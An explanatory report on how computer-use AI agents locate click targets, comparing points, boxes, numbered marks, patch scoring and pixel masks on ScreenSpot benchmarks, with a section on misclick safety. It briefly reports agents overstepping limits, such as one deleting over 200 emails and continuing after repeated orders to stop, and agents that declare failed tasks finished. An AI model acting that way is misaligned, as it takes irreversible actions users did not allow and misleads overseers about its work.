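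OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask the user before it completes an action with outside effects, such as sending an email. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for a confirmation. In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a model based on o3, and OpenAI (2025) reported that it scored 94% on the same test and 100% on the test's financial transactions. These percentages do not measure how accurately the model clicks.

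### When a misclick bypasses the confirmation

Operator's model determines when to request confirmation from the user. It can do so before clicking Send when its plan is to send an email. But if the plan is to save a draft and the click lands on Send by mistake, the email goes out without a confirmation request, because the planned step is harmless and the rule doesn't call for one. A model with a perfect confirmation rate could make the same mistake.

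As confirmations improve, misclicks can account for a growing share of the remaining risk. Suppose a task includes one deliberate risky action, which the model gets wrong 5% of the time, and 39 other clicks, each with a 0.01% chance of hitting a destructive control that acts at once. Without confirmations, the deliberate action contributes a risk of 5% and the other clicks about 0.4%. If the model asks for confirmation of the deliberate action 94% of the time and the user catches every error it asks about, the risk from that action falls to 0.3%. The risk from misclicks stays at 0.4% and is now more than half of the total.

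An application's own confirmation dialog appears whenever a click lands on Delete, whether or not the model was aiming for it. So it can also catch a stray click, unless the model confirms the dialog by mistake.

The program around the agent can offer similar protection. Before it sends a click, it can look up the control at that position and ask the user to confirm if the control is destructive. The lookup works only if the accessibility tree or page code identifies the control correctly. A second model that judges the click from the screenshot may share the first model's grounding problem. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a case in which a checking system mistook a click on the "Slide" menu for one on the "Window" menu and diverted an agent that had been acting correctly. If a checking system mistook a harmful click for a correct one, it would let the click through. Some newer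 methods instead withhold a click when the model is uncertain where the target is.

Operator also has a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites, such as email services, and pauses it if the user becomes inactive. OpenAI applies this by site, so it covers stray clicks as well as deliberate ones. But a user who is watching can't necessarily stop an email from being sent.

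Undo helps only if the agent or the user notices the error, and agents often misjudge the state of their work. In tests by Wu and colleagues, on average 44% of the runs in graphical programs that Doubao declared finished had failed. In one, it stopped after six steps with an empty canvas because it took a tab that is highlighted by default as evidence of success. The Salesforce agent that reported a change in an unchanged list might equally have missed an unwanted change.

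Restoring a whole system is also harder in live services than in test environments. A virtual machine can return to a saved state. Dai and colleagues had no practical way to do this for Salesforce, so they saved a set of configuration files and reverted the ones that each task was expected to change. If a stray click altered some other setting, that change could remain after the reset.

Some actions affect people who can't undo them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system. When the user asked it to undo the removal, it said it could not restore the person's place. The agent had acted through a programming interface rather than by clicking, but a misplaced click on a "Remove" button could cause the same problem.

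### OpenAI's computer-use safety figures for 2026

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 2.4% on an internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower is better, against 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark measures misaligned outcomes on tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke misbehaviour, so neither percentage is an error rate per click or per ordinary task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls among the harmful actions OpenAI tested for in browsing and workplace settings.

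For this comparison, OpenAI switched off the confirmation policy and AutoReview, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions. It notes that users of its Codex product never work without confirmations. With AutoReview on, the figures are 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. AutoReview reduced the older model's bad outcomes by about four-fifths but the newer model's by only a quarter, though the newer model had far fewer to begin with.

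A misclick that deleted data might count as a bad outcome on this benchmark, but the totals don't separate misclicks from bad decisions. OpenAI separately reports click accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of small targets, where Astra scores 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. More accurate clicking may therefore have contributed to the safer outcomes, although results on tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour probably depend more on judgement.

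### The incident record

None of these benchmarks, incident studies or system cards documents a misplaced click that caused a deletion, payment or message. *ConClick* (2026) warns of hypothetical cases in which an agent submits a payment instead of reviewing an invoice, or permanently deletes an important file.

The irreversible actions with a known cause came from bad judgement. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, includes an agent that misread a detail on the screen and placed an irreversible order. Another agent put unsupported details into a draft and later sent it. In a third case, the agent clicked accurately but chose a control with the wrong function for the task. In the much milder example of a grounding failure, the agent typed without first selecting the right field, then did the same again.

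The file deletions that made news in 2026 came from commands that agents ran, which don't involve click points. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent running on OpenClaw that irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. However the agent deleted each email, a single misplaced click is unlikely to explain a mass deletion that continued after she told it to stop.

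This doesn't show that misclicks have never caused such losses. Researchers mostly test agents in virtual machines and sandboxes, where a wrong deletion harms nobody, and a user who finds an email missing may have no record of the click. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know the intended control, where the click landed and which control was there. OpenAI's descriptions of Operator's five serious errors include none of these details.

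## Points, boxes and numbered elements compared on the same model

Published scores rarely show whether points or boxes cause fewer misclicks, because models that differ in output format usually also differ in size, training data and screenshot resolution. A few teams have changed the output format while keeping the model and data fixed. Their results mostly favour points, but by small margins.

### Four pairings of output and reward

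Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, used reinforcement learning, with six answers per prompt, to train Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. After 500 steps they tested it on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of over 1,200 instructions for phone, desktop and web screenshots. The untrained model scored 72.6%, and all four pairings of output and reward improved on that:

| Output | Reward | ScreenSpot accuracy | Where the reward and the click disagree |
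|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 79.9% | A tiny box in the middle of a button scores 0, though its click works |
| Box | The IoU itself | 81.6% | A box whose click lands below the button can score 0.25, and the tiny box 0.05 |
| Point | 1 within 80 pixels of the target's centre, otherwise 0 | 82.7% | A click on the icon next to the target scores 1 |
| Point | 1 inside the target's box, otherwise 0 | 83.4% | Never, if the box matches the clickable region |

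Since an IoU above 0.5 guarantees a hit, the first reward never goes to a misclick, but it also gives no credit to many boxes whose centres would have hit the target. If none of the six answers passes the threshold, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about position from them. Continuous IoU still ranks those answers, which may explain its better result, although it sometimes ranks a miss above a hit.

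The distance reward ignores the size of the target. In a toolbar of 16-pixel icons set 4 pixels apart, it gives full credit for a click on the centre of any of the three nearest icons on either side of the target. In a text field 600 pixels wide, it gives no credit for a click 100 pixels from the centre, even though that click would work. The last reward is calculated the same way as point-in-box accuracy, so training on it directly optimizes the benchmark's metric. Kang and colleagues conclude that the best design is the one that matches the purpose of the task.

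### How much of the gap comes from the output

The best point model beat the two box models by 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points, but the models were also trained with different rewards. The reward was based on overlap for both box models and on the position of the click for both point models. Kang and colleagues didn't train a box model with a reward for whether the centre of its box hits the target, which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the output. Their supervised baseline suggests that the reward matters. When the same model was trained to copy correct boxes, it reached 82.6%, better than either box model trained with reinforcement learning and 0.8 points below the best point model.

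Chance may also account for some of the differences. A gap of 1.8 points on ScreenSpot is about 22 instructions. If two models had different outcomes on a tenth of the instructions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.9 points. The 1.8-point gap would then be two standard errors, and the 0.7-point gap between the two point rewards would be less than one. Kang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, so this estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

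In their later experiments, accuracy was sensitive to the training settings. They kept the point output and the in-box reward, and adjusted a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. A weaker penalty that grows with the reward raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.4%, but weakening it too far cut accuracy to 77.5%. Drawing eight answers per prompt instead of six lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, a drop as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four pairings.

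The comparison also covers only one model and an easy benchmark. The finished GuirlVG model scores 88.7% on ScreenSpot but 36.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where targets are much smaller, and Kang and colleagues didn't repeat the four pairings there. They also don't report where the missed clicks landed. During training, the distance reward would count a click on a Delete icon next to the target as a success, yet the model trained with it scored only 0.7 points below the best one. ScreenSpot's controls are mostly large and well separated, so clicking slightly off target may barely lower a model's score.

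### Four formats with the same training loss

Supervised training avoids confusing output with reward because the model learns to write the correct numbers, whatever they describe. In *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used supervised training to compare four formats on a small Microsoft model. GPT-4o first wrote a detailed description of each target, so the small model mostly had to place the click rather than work out which control to use.

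| What the model writes | Clicks that hit, ScreenSpot-v2 | Clicks that hit, ScreenSpot-Pro | Boxes with IoU above 0.5, ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 85.5% | 30.6% | – |
| Two opposite corners | 84.7% | 30.0% | 59.6% |
| One corner, width and height | 84.2% | 29.4% | 58.9% |
| Centre, width and height | 85.0% | 30.4% | 57.1% |

Points did best on both ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot, and ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-Pro, however, they beat ordinary corner boxes by only about nine of the 1,581 instructions.

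The order of the formats fits the way the program calculates the click. When the model writes the centre first, the program clicks at that point, so a wrong width or height doesn't move the click. When the model writes a corner and a size, the program adds half the width to the left edge to get the horizontal position, so an error in either number shifts the click.

Corner boxes show no sign of the possible gain from averaging two edges, probably because the model tends to misplace both edges together.

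The boxes also often failed to match the extent of the controls. The corner format's 84.7% hit rate is made up of 59.6% with an IoU above 0.5 and 25.1% with an IoU of 0.5 or less, so about three in ten successful clicks came from poorly fitting boxes. A program that used these boxes to keep clicks away from a neighbouring Delete button would often have the wrong edges.

To get more precise boxes, Zhang and colleagues also tried using the model's point to select a box drawn by OmniParser. This worked very badly on phone screens. On desktop and web screens, it produced more boxes with an IoU above 0.8 than the corner format (30.9% against 28.3%), but fewer with an IoU above 0.5.

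*SeeClick* (2024), an earlier paper, also favors points. It describes its model's points as "marginally better than bounding boxes" but gives no figures, and it uses points for its final evaluation. Most of the model's wrong clicks fell near the target.

Other training choices had far larger effects than the format. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 24.8% to 32.8% by randomly shrinking the training screenshots, which gave the model practice with small controls. In a separate test, putting the instruction before the image instead of after it added 2.9 points.

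### Points and boxes with a second look

A box's size can be used to set how far to zoom in, a possible advantage that a single click doesn't test. *R-VLM* (Park, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had a model make a first guess, cropped the screenshot around it, enlarged the crop and asked the model again. The crop around a box was a fixed multiple of the predicted width and height, so smaller controls were magnified more, while the crop around a point was always 30% of the screenshot's width and height.

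Giving the SeeClick model a second look, without further training, raised its ScreenSpot accuracy from 53.4% to 61.8% with points and 61.7% with boxes. Point and box versions were also trained with a loss that gives partial credit to near misses, measured by distance for points and by overlap for boxes. On a set of Android tasks, the point version hit 70.5% of its click targets and the box version 71.0%.

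The ScreenSpot averages are nearly equal, but the results for icons differ more. Points were better on web icons (49.0% against 42.2%) and desktop icons (52.1% against 47.1%), while boxes were better on phone icons (60.3% against 54.2%). Park and colleagues don't explain this, but the size of the crop may be part of the reason. On a screenshot 1920 pixels wide, the crop around a point extends 288 pixels to each side. If the model predicts a box 40 pixels wide and the program enlarges it by a factor of five, the crop extends only 100 pixels to each side. This smaller crop gives a sharper view when the first guess is good, but a guess 150 pixels off leaves the target outside the crop, where the second prediction can't reach it. In Park and colleagues' analysis of their trained box model's failures on icons, the first crop had missed the target in 39% of cases.

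Some newer systems use both points and boxes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POINTS-GUI-G*, rewrote existing datasets from many sources as two standard tasks, one asking for a box and the other for a centre point. A later stage of reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a point inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. The model reached 95.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 59.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. These results show that one model can learn both tasks, but Zhao and colleagues don't compare the two, so we can't tell which works better. They also report a gain of more than 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro from changes that brought the image resolutions in training and use closer together.

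*AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) asks for a click point and a box in the same answer, and its reward is a weighted sum of their scores. *GUI-C²* (2026) also rewards both, and it uses the box to help decide whether to refine the answer. In designs like these, the point determines the click, and the box can serve other purposes without making the click less accurate.

A box can also help when the program samples several answers and looks for agreement. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) found that such voting helped models that output boxes more than models that output points. To measure overlap between points, the program first has to expand each one into a box of guessed size. However, these were different models, so their training may explain some of the difference.

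### Choosing a number instead of a position

With numbered elements, the model chooses a number instead of estimating a position. In Set-of-Mark prompting, a parser such as OmniParser finds the controls in the screenshot, and the program draws a numbered label on each one. Web agents often use indices from the page's code instead.

Numbering the controls used to improve accuracy greatly. In a comparison by Park and colleagues, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, hit 16.2% of ScreenSpot's targets when it had to give coordinates. Kang and colleagues report 73.0% for OmniParser, whose developers paired it with GPT-4V to choose among numbered controls. Models trained to give coordinates have since scored higher, including GuirlVG at 88.7%.

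*GPTNT* (2026) tests models on a computer game about defusing a bomb. In one part, five models received simple instructions such as "Click on the first wire" and answered either with the label of a mark or with coordinates. The last two columns cover one puzzle, Who's on First, in which the player presses buttons with words on them.

| Model | All puzzles, marks | All puzzles, coordinates | Who's on First, marks | Who's on First, coordinates |
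|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 44.6% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 68.8% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4% | 4.5% | 68.5% | 1.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 53.7% | 29.6% | 22.2% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.8% | 49.4% | 70.4% | 88.5% |

Every model scored higher overall with marks than with coordinates, by 15 to 76 points. The largest gap, for GPT-5.2, is probably a misleading measure of how well the model sees the screen. *GPTNT* attributes the result to weak spatial grounding, but a score near zero on almost every puzzle could also come from a mismatch in coordinate conventions. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better on the small targets of ScreenSpot-Pro. Without GPT-5.2, the average gap is about 26 points. Some of that may be luck, since a model is more likely to guess the right mark from a limited number than to guess the right position.

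On Who's on First, four of the five models did better with coordinates than with marks. The cause is unclear, but the marks may have covered the words or distracted from them. In recorded games, InternVL mistook the colour of a mark for the colour of the object under it. So marks remove the problem of placing the click, but they can make it harder to choose the right control.

### When the parser misses a control

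The two routes fail at different steps. Their success rates are roughly:

P(success with numbers) = P(the target has its own mark) × P(the model picks that mark) × P(a click on its centre works)

P(success with coordinates) = P(the model picks the right control) × P(the click lands on it)

If the model chooses equally well with or without numbered elements, and clicking the centre of a marked control always works, numbers are better only when the parser finds a larger share of the targets than the model can hit unaided. An agent hits the 16-pixel icons in the earlier illustration 46.6% of the time, so a parser that finds half of them is an improvement. For a model that places 95% of its clicks correctly, the parser has to find more than 95% of the targets.

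Parsers can miss many of the controls in office software. *GUI-360°* (2025) tested several parsers on screens from Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OmniParser found 46% of the annotated controls overall, and its second version found only 22% of those in Excel. The Excel figure may be lower than it would be for the controls an agent usually needs, because Excel has so many cells. But a model can't choose an unmarked control by number, however well it reasons. An agent limited to indices could not have finished the Salesforce task with the "Add" button until Dai and colleagues modified the page parser.

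Merged controls can be more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose Cancel runs from x = 100 to x = 160 and Delete from x = 168 to x = 268, and the parser draws one box around both. The centre of that box, x = 184, is on Delete. If a model picks the box because it contains the word "Cancel", the click will delete the item, even though the model chose the right label and the program clicked the intended point.

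A misplaced click can land harmlessly on empty background, as most of the misses did in the icon illustration, but when a model picks the wrong number, the program clicks the centre of another control. With page indices, though, the program can often check the control's name before it clicks. *GPTNT* reports only whether each answer was correct, so its figures don't show how often a wrong mark would have been harmful.

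Developers still use numbered elements with strong models. *Fara-1.5* (2026) tests Set-of-Mark agents built on GPT-5 and o3 on live websites, but it compares them with coordinate agents built on other models. Any difference in results could therefore come from the models or from the output format.

### How large the effect is

In supervised training with the same model and data, points beat the box formats by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. When the model took a second, zoomed look, the difference was at most half a percentage point, and each format was sometimes ahead. The spread of 3.5 percentage points in *GuirlVG* is an upper estimate because it includes the effect of the reward. Predicting the whole clickable region is a bigger change than switching from a box to a point. *Seg2Click* (2026) found in matched comparisons that predicting the region beat predicting coordinates on three benchmarks.

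Switching from boxes to points is unlikely to change a very accurate agent's error rate by a full percentage point. On ScreenSpot-v2, Zhang and colleagues' model missed 14.5% of its clicks with points and 15.3% with corner boxes, so points avoided about one miss in twenty. If that proportion held for an agent that misses 1% of its clicks with boxes, points would lower the rate only to about 0.95%. A full percentage point could matter a great deal in long tasks. If errors are independent, missing 2% of clicks instead of 1% raises the chance of at least one misclick in a 40-click task from 33% to 55%.

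Numbered elements can have a much larger effect, around 26 points on average for four models in the bomb game. That advantage depends on reliable marks and should shrink as models get better at placing clicks. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five with coordinates, gained the least from marks.

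## GUI-Actor and Seg2Click: predicting the clickable region

*GUI-Actor* and *Seg2Click* mark the target by scoring regions of the screenshot instead of writing coordinates. *GUI-Actor* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and two universities, scores coarse squares of the image, while *Seg2Click* (October 2026) scores individual pixels.

### How GUI-Actor scores patches

A vision-language model cuts a screenshot into square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. In the Qwen models that GUI-Actor builds on, a patch is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot has about 2,600 of them. Where an ordinary model would write coordinates, GUI-Actor writes a special marker, which has a vector of its own. An added component, the action head, compares the marker with every patch:

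1. A layer lets the patches exchange information, so that patches of the same button end up with similar vectors.
2. Two small networks convert the marker's vector and the patch vectors into a common form, z for the marker and zᵢ for patch i.
3. Each patch gets the score αᵢ = z·zᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. The better the match, the higher the score.
4. The scores become weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ).

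This kind of comparison is known as attention, and the weights form a map of where the target probably is.

In training, every patch that the target's bounding box touches counts as positive, however small the overlap, and all others count as negative. If there are k positive patches, the desired weight pᵢ is 1/k for each of them and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is

loss = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/aᵢ)

Unlike a model trained on centre points, GUI-Actor is therefore not penalised for attending to a valid spot away from the centre. But the loss also pushes it to spread its attention evenly across the patches that touch the target. Suppose a target touches two patches. A model that gives them 90% and 10% of its attention has a loss of 0.51, using natural logarithms. A model that gives them 45% each and the remaining 10% to a distant Delete icon has a loss of only 0.11, even though the first model kept all its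 attention on patches that touch the target.

### A verifier for the candidates

GUI-Actor's map usually contains several plausible places to click, all produced in one pass. Repeatedly sampling a model that outputs coordinates gives much less variety. In one example, the first sample was (0.898, 0.667) and the second was (0.899, 0.666), as fractions of the screen.

A second, smaller model, the verifier, can choose among the candidates. The program draws a hollow red circle at a candidate position, crops the screenshot around it and prompts the verifier to classify the position as right for the instruction (True) or not (False). The candidate's score is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), where P is the probability the verifier assigns to each answer. The program checks up to 20 patches, starting with the one that has the most attention, and stops at the first score above a threshold (0.95 on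 ScreenSpot-Pro). If no score passes, it picks the highest-scoring candidate.

The Microsoft team trained the verifier on 730,000 screenshots, each marked with a circle, which was on the correct target in half of them. For the other half, they put the circle at the centre of another control or at a random point outside the target. On a screen with dozens of controls, few of these circles will fall on the icon right beside the target, so the training data probably had few examples of the misclicks that are hardest to distinguish from correct clicks.

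### The 2025 results

The 7-billion-parameter version of GUI-Actor scored 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while UI-TARS-72B, a coordinate model about ten times its size, scored 38.1%. Part of GUI-Actor's lead came from a newer base model. When built on Qwen2-VL, the base of UI-TARS, it scored 40.7%. GPT-6 Astra now scores 92.7%, far above both models.

Adding the verifier raised the 44.6% to 47.7%, though not everywhere. On scientific software, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 47.2%.

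In a more direct comparison, *GUI-Actor* compares patch scoring with coordinate models that use the same base model and training data. The coordinate models scored 15.6% with points and 13.8% with boxes, while patch scoring reached 40.7%. That gap of about 25 percentage points is far larger than the difference between points and boxes, but the coordinate models look weak. Aguvis-7B, the published version of the same coordinate method, scored 22.9%, and UI-TARS-7B reached 35.7% with more data and longer training. The coordinate models' accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro also peaked early in training and then declined.

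The team also tried GUI-Actor in a running agent on 49 Windows tasks, with GPT-4o planning the steps. The agent completed 6 tasks, two other systems completed 5 each, and a fourth, which used the coordinate model, completed 2. These counts are too small to rank the top three.

### Two icons and one patch

The two 16-pixel icons in the Delete button illustration are 4 pixels apart. Suppose the target runs from x = 20 to x = 36 and its neighbour from 40 to 56, while one patch runs from 0 to 28 and the next from 28 to 56. Both patches touch the target, so both count as positive, each with a desired weight of one half. But the second patch contains only half of the target and all of the neighbour.

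If the program clicks the centre of the best patch, it can't hit the target. The first patch's centre (x = 14) is on empty background, 6 pixels left of the target, and the second's (x = 42) is on the neighbouring icon, assuming the icons and patch centres line up vertically. So a perfectly trained model would be as likely to click the neighbour as the background.

This layout is common for small icons. A 16-pixel square icon placed at random on the grid has a 33% chance, or (16/28)², of containing the centre of any patch. For a 10-pixel icon, the chance is 13%.

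*GUI-Actor* partly handles icons that lie between patches. It joins neighbouring high-scoring patches into a cluster and adds the cluster's centre, weighted by the verifier's scores, to the candidates. In the example, equal weights put the centre at x = 28, the middle of the target. If the second patch weighs four times as much as the first, the centre moves to 36.4, just outside the target. The paper still lists very small elements as a limitation, especially icons under 10 pixels in precision work such as computer-aided design.

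*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how GUI-Actor-7B's accuracy depends on target size. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the model hit 60.3% of targets larger than 1,764 square pixels, but only 17.5% of those between 196 and 784 square pixels, a range that includes 16×16-pixel icons. The patch grid can't fully explain this gap, because small targets are hard for coordinate models too.

### Better labels for the same patches

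V2P keeps GUI-Actor's patches and training data but changes the training objective. The desired attention weight peaks at the target's centre and falls off with distance, and V2P adds a penalty for attention on patches outside the box. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 44.6% to 52.5%. It was 47.5% without the central peak and 44.3% with neither change.

Chen and colleagues examined 182 instructions on which V2P corrected a GUI-Actor miss. In 92 of them, GUI-Actor's attention had spread to the background or to other controls, and in 65 it hadn't distinguished the target's centre from its edges. The overall scores imply a net gain of about 125 correct clicks. If the 182 are all of V2P's corrections, it must also have missed about 57 targets that GUI-Actor hit.

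Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, tested a similar change on a 3B version of GUI-Actor, weighting each positive patch by its overlap with the target and its distance from the target's centre. This change alone raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 37.6% to 42.8%.

Neither change would help with the two icons above. The patches overlap the target equally and their centres are equally far from its middle, so they would still get the same weight in the labels, even though one contains background and the other contains the neighbouring icon.

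Zooming in helps with such cases because each patch then covers less of the screen. Zhou and colleagues counted near misses on ScreenSpot-Pro. After one pass over the whole screenshot, 158 of their model's clicks missed the target but would have counted as hits if its box had been one patch larger. After a second pass at twice the size, 39 such near misses remained. Across all distances up to five patches, the second pass corrected 215 clicks and made 33 correct ones wrong. They don't report how many of the near misses had landed on another control.

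*MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang et al., 2026) instead refines the position inside the patch. The model picks a 28-pixel patch, then one of its four 14-pixel quarters, then one of nine positions within that quarter. These positions are about 4.7 pixels apart, so a 16-pixel icon always contains at least nine. The model scored 61.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, more than 5 points above a version that writes coordinates as text. But it no longer predicts a region, since each training example again has a single correct position.

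### How Seg2Click draws a mask

Seg2Click also predicts a region, but at a finer resolution, by scoring each pixel within every patch. With Qwen3.5 as the base model, a patch is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 scores. The scores form a mask, which is a map of the pixels where a click should work.

The model computes the pixel scores from two representations of each patch, one from the image encoder and one from the language model, which has also processed the rest of the screenshot. It adjusts these representations according to the instruction. A small network then processes neighbouring patches together and outputs the scores.

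No one has to trace the outlines of controls for training. The program fills in the target's bounding box, marking every pixel inside it 1 and every other pixel 0. Half of the loss checks each pixel separately. By itself this would be a poor guide, because a 16-pixel icon covers 256 of the 2 million pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, and an empty mask would get more than 99.9% of them right. The other half, called the Dice loss, therefore measures overlap. With P for the predicted mask and Y for the correct one, it is roughly

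1 − 2 Σ(P × Y) / (ΣP + ΣY)

An empty mask scores close to 1 on this, the worst value, and a perfect mask scores 0.

The program keeps all pixels that score at least 0.5, finds the largest connected area and clicks its centroid, the average position of its pixels. In the example with two icons, an ideal mask covers x = 20 to 36 and leaves out the neighbour, even though both icons share a patch, so the centroid is at x = 28. In a test with a 3B model, drawing the mask and finding the click took only 42 to 64 milliseconds per screenshot, and the method doesn't use a verifier.

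### Masks against coordinates and patches

*Seg2Click* compares the three outputs on the same small base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with the same training data:

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 86.5% | 88.9% | 42.8% | 676 of 1,581 |
| Patch scores (GUI-Actor) | 87.3% | 89.5% | 39.4% | 623 of 1,581 |
| Pixel mask (Seg2Click) | 87.4% | 89.9% | 44.3% | 700 of 1,581 |

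Predicting a mask gave 77 more correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro than scoring patches, and 58 of these came from office, design and scientific software. If two models had different outcomes on a fifth of the instructions, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 clicks, so a lead of 77 is too large to attribute to chance. By the same estimate, the mask's lead of 24 clicks over predicting coordinates is only 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance.

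That smaller lead also came entirely from targets with text. The published percentages imply that the mask hit 26 more text targets than coordinates did, but 2 fewer icons. A finer region ought to help most with small unlabelled icons, so this result only weakly supports the idea that masks prevent misclicks in crowded toolbars.

The mask model's size could also explain its lead. It had 40.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 13.3 million for the coordinate model and 21.7 million for the patch-scoring model. A mask model with 19.8 million did equally well on ScreenSpot-Pro, so the extra parameters don't explain the lead over patch scoring. But a mask model with 14.2 million, which also lacked the direct image description, scored 42.1%, slightly below the coordinate model.

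In the reproduction of GUI-Actor, coordinate prediction beat patch scoring, the reverse of the original result. The original base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro before training, so it had to learn to write coordinates almost from scratch. Newer base models have probably had far more training on coordinates. The reproduction also trained only small add-on weights and the action head, while GUI-Actor trained the whole model. This difference may have put patch scoring at a disadvantage.

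With larger base models, Seg2Click reached 47.00% at 3B and 55.22% at 9B. There is no coordinate or patch model to compare with at 9B, but several methods use the same 3B base, Qwen2.5-VL:

| Method | What the model scores | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | Patches, equal labels | 42.2% |
| GUI-Actor with verifier | Patches, equal labels | 45.9% |
| Seg2Click | Pixels | 47.0% |
| V2P | Patches, labels that peak at the centre | 48.5% |
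| GUI-AIMA, smaller training set | Patches, labels weighted by overlap and distance | 49.8% |

The models use different training methods, and GUI-AIMA also uses different data, so the table doesn't show which output is best. It does suggest that better labels can improve patch prediction at least as much as switching to pixel prediction.

Seg2Click scores individual pixels but still misses most very small controls. On targets that cover at most 0.01% of the screenshot, which is a square about 29 pixels wide on a 4K screen, the 3B model hit 11% and the 9B model hit 23%. The 9B model hit 75% of targets that cover at least 0.1% of the screenshot. What the model recognises in each patch seems to limit accuracy. The 0.8B model's accuracy fell to 22% when the mask used image features from before the model merges them into larger patches. These features are finer but carry less meaning.

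### When the mask spreads over neighbouring controls

*Seg2Click* shows four failures, and in all of them the mask extends beyond the target. In three, it spreads over adjacent layer controls, paragraph alignment buttons or colour swatches, and the centroid falls outside the target. The model found the correct group of controls but didn't separate the controls within it. In the fourth, the mask covers a radio button and its label, and the click lands on the label. That may not be a misclick, since many interfaces also accept a click on the label, but a static screenshot can't show whether this one does.

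The effect of a spread depends on the layout. Suppose that a third 16-pixel icon follows the first two, from x = 60 to x = 76:

- If the mask covers the target, the next icon and the gap between them, the centroid is x = 38. The click lands in the gap and does nothing.
- If it covers all three icons and both gaps, the centroid is x = 48, the exact centre of the middle icon. If that icon is Delete, the click deletes something.
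- If it covers the first two icons but not the gap, there are two separate areas, and the program picks the larger. With 250 pixels marked on the target and 256 on its neighbour, it clicks the middle of the neighbour.

The rule counts every pixel above 0.5 equally. In the last case, the model could assign a probability of 0.95 to every marked pixel on the target and 0.55 to those on the neighbour, and the click would still go to the neighbour. If a mask instead extends past the target evenly on both sides, the click still hits the target, so a high grounding score doesn't prove that the masks are accurate.

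Predicting a region can fail where controls are crowded because the region's centroid can fall in the middle of another control, just as choosing the wrong number can put the click there. A wide gap between buttons doesn't prevent this error, so a coordinate model's random scatter is sometimes safer.

*Seg2Click* suggests choosing the click by the model's confidence but doesn't test this. The four examples don't show how often masks spread, and none involves a destructive control. A developer can still look at the mask after a miss to see whether the model marked the wrong area or the centroid rule picked a bad point within a reasonable one. A single pair of coordinates wouldn't show this.

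## ScreenSpot-Pro: small targets on professional screens

Most recent comparisons between click formats use ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software whose targets are usually tiny. When it appeared in 2025, the best model hit fewer than one target in five, while GPT-6 Astra now hits more than nine in ten.

### From cropped screenshots to full screens

SeeClick introduced the original ScreenSpot in 2024. ScreenSpot-v2, the corrected version, has 1,272 instructions, and good models now get about 95% of them right.

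Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) objected in *ScreenSpot-Pro* that ScreenSpot shows only cropped parts of the screen, which makes targets look larger than they are in real use. Their benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full screenshot. The screenshots come from 23 professional programs, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, on three operating systems.

People with at least five years' experience of the software recorded the tasks, where possible during their normal work. When they pressed a shortcut key, a capture tool took a screenshot and displayed it over the screen, and they immediately drew the target's box and wrote the instruction. At least two annotators then checked that each instruction matched only one control and that the box closely followed the clickable area.

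Li and colleagues preferred screens with resolutions above 1920 by 1080 and turned off display scaling, the setting that enlarges text and controls on such monitors. Many people leave scaling on, so the benchmark's controls are probably smaller than they would be on a typical user's screen.

The score is point-in-box accuracy, with the centre of a predicted box counted as the click.

### Target size and accuracy

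In ScreenSpot-Pro, the average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 4K screen (3840 by 2160 pixels), 0.07% is the area of a square 76 pixels wide, and 2.01% is the area of a square 408 pixels wide. Shrinking the screenshot to 1280 by 720 reduces the width of the smaller square to 25 pixels.

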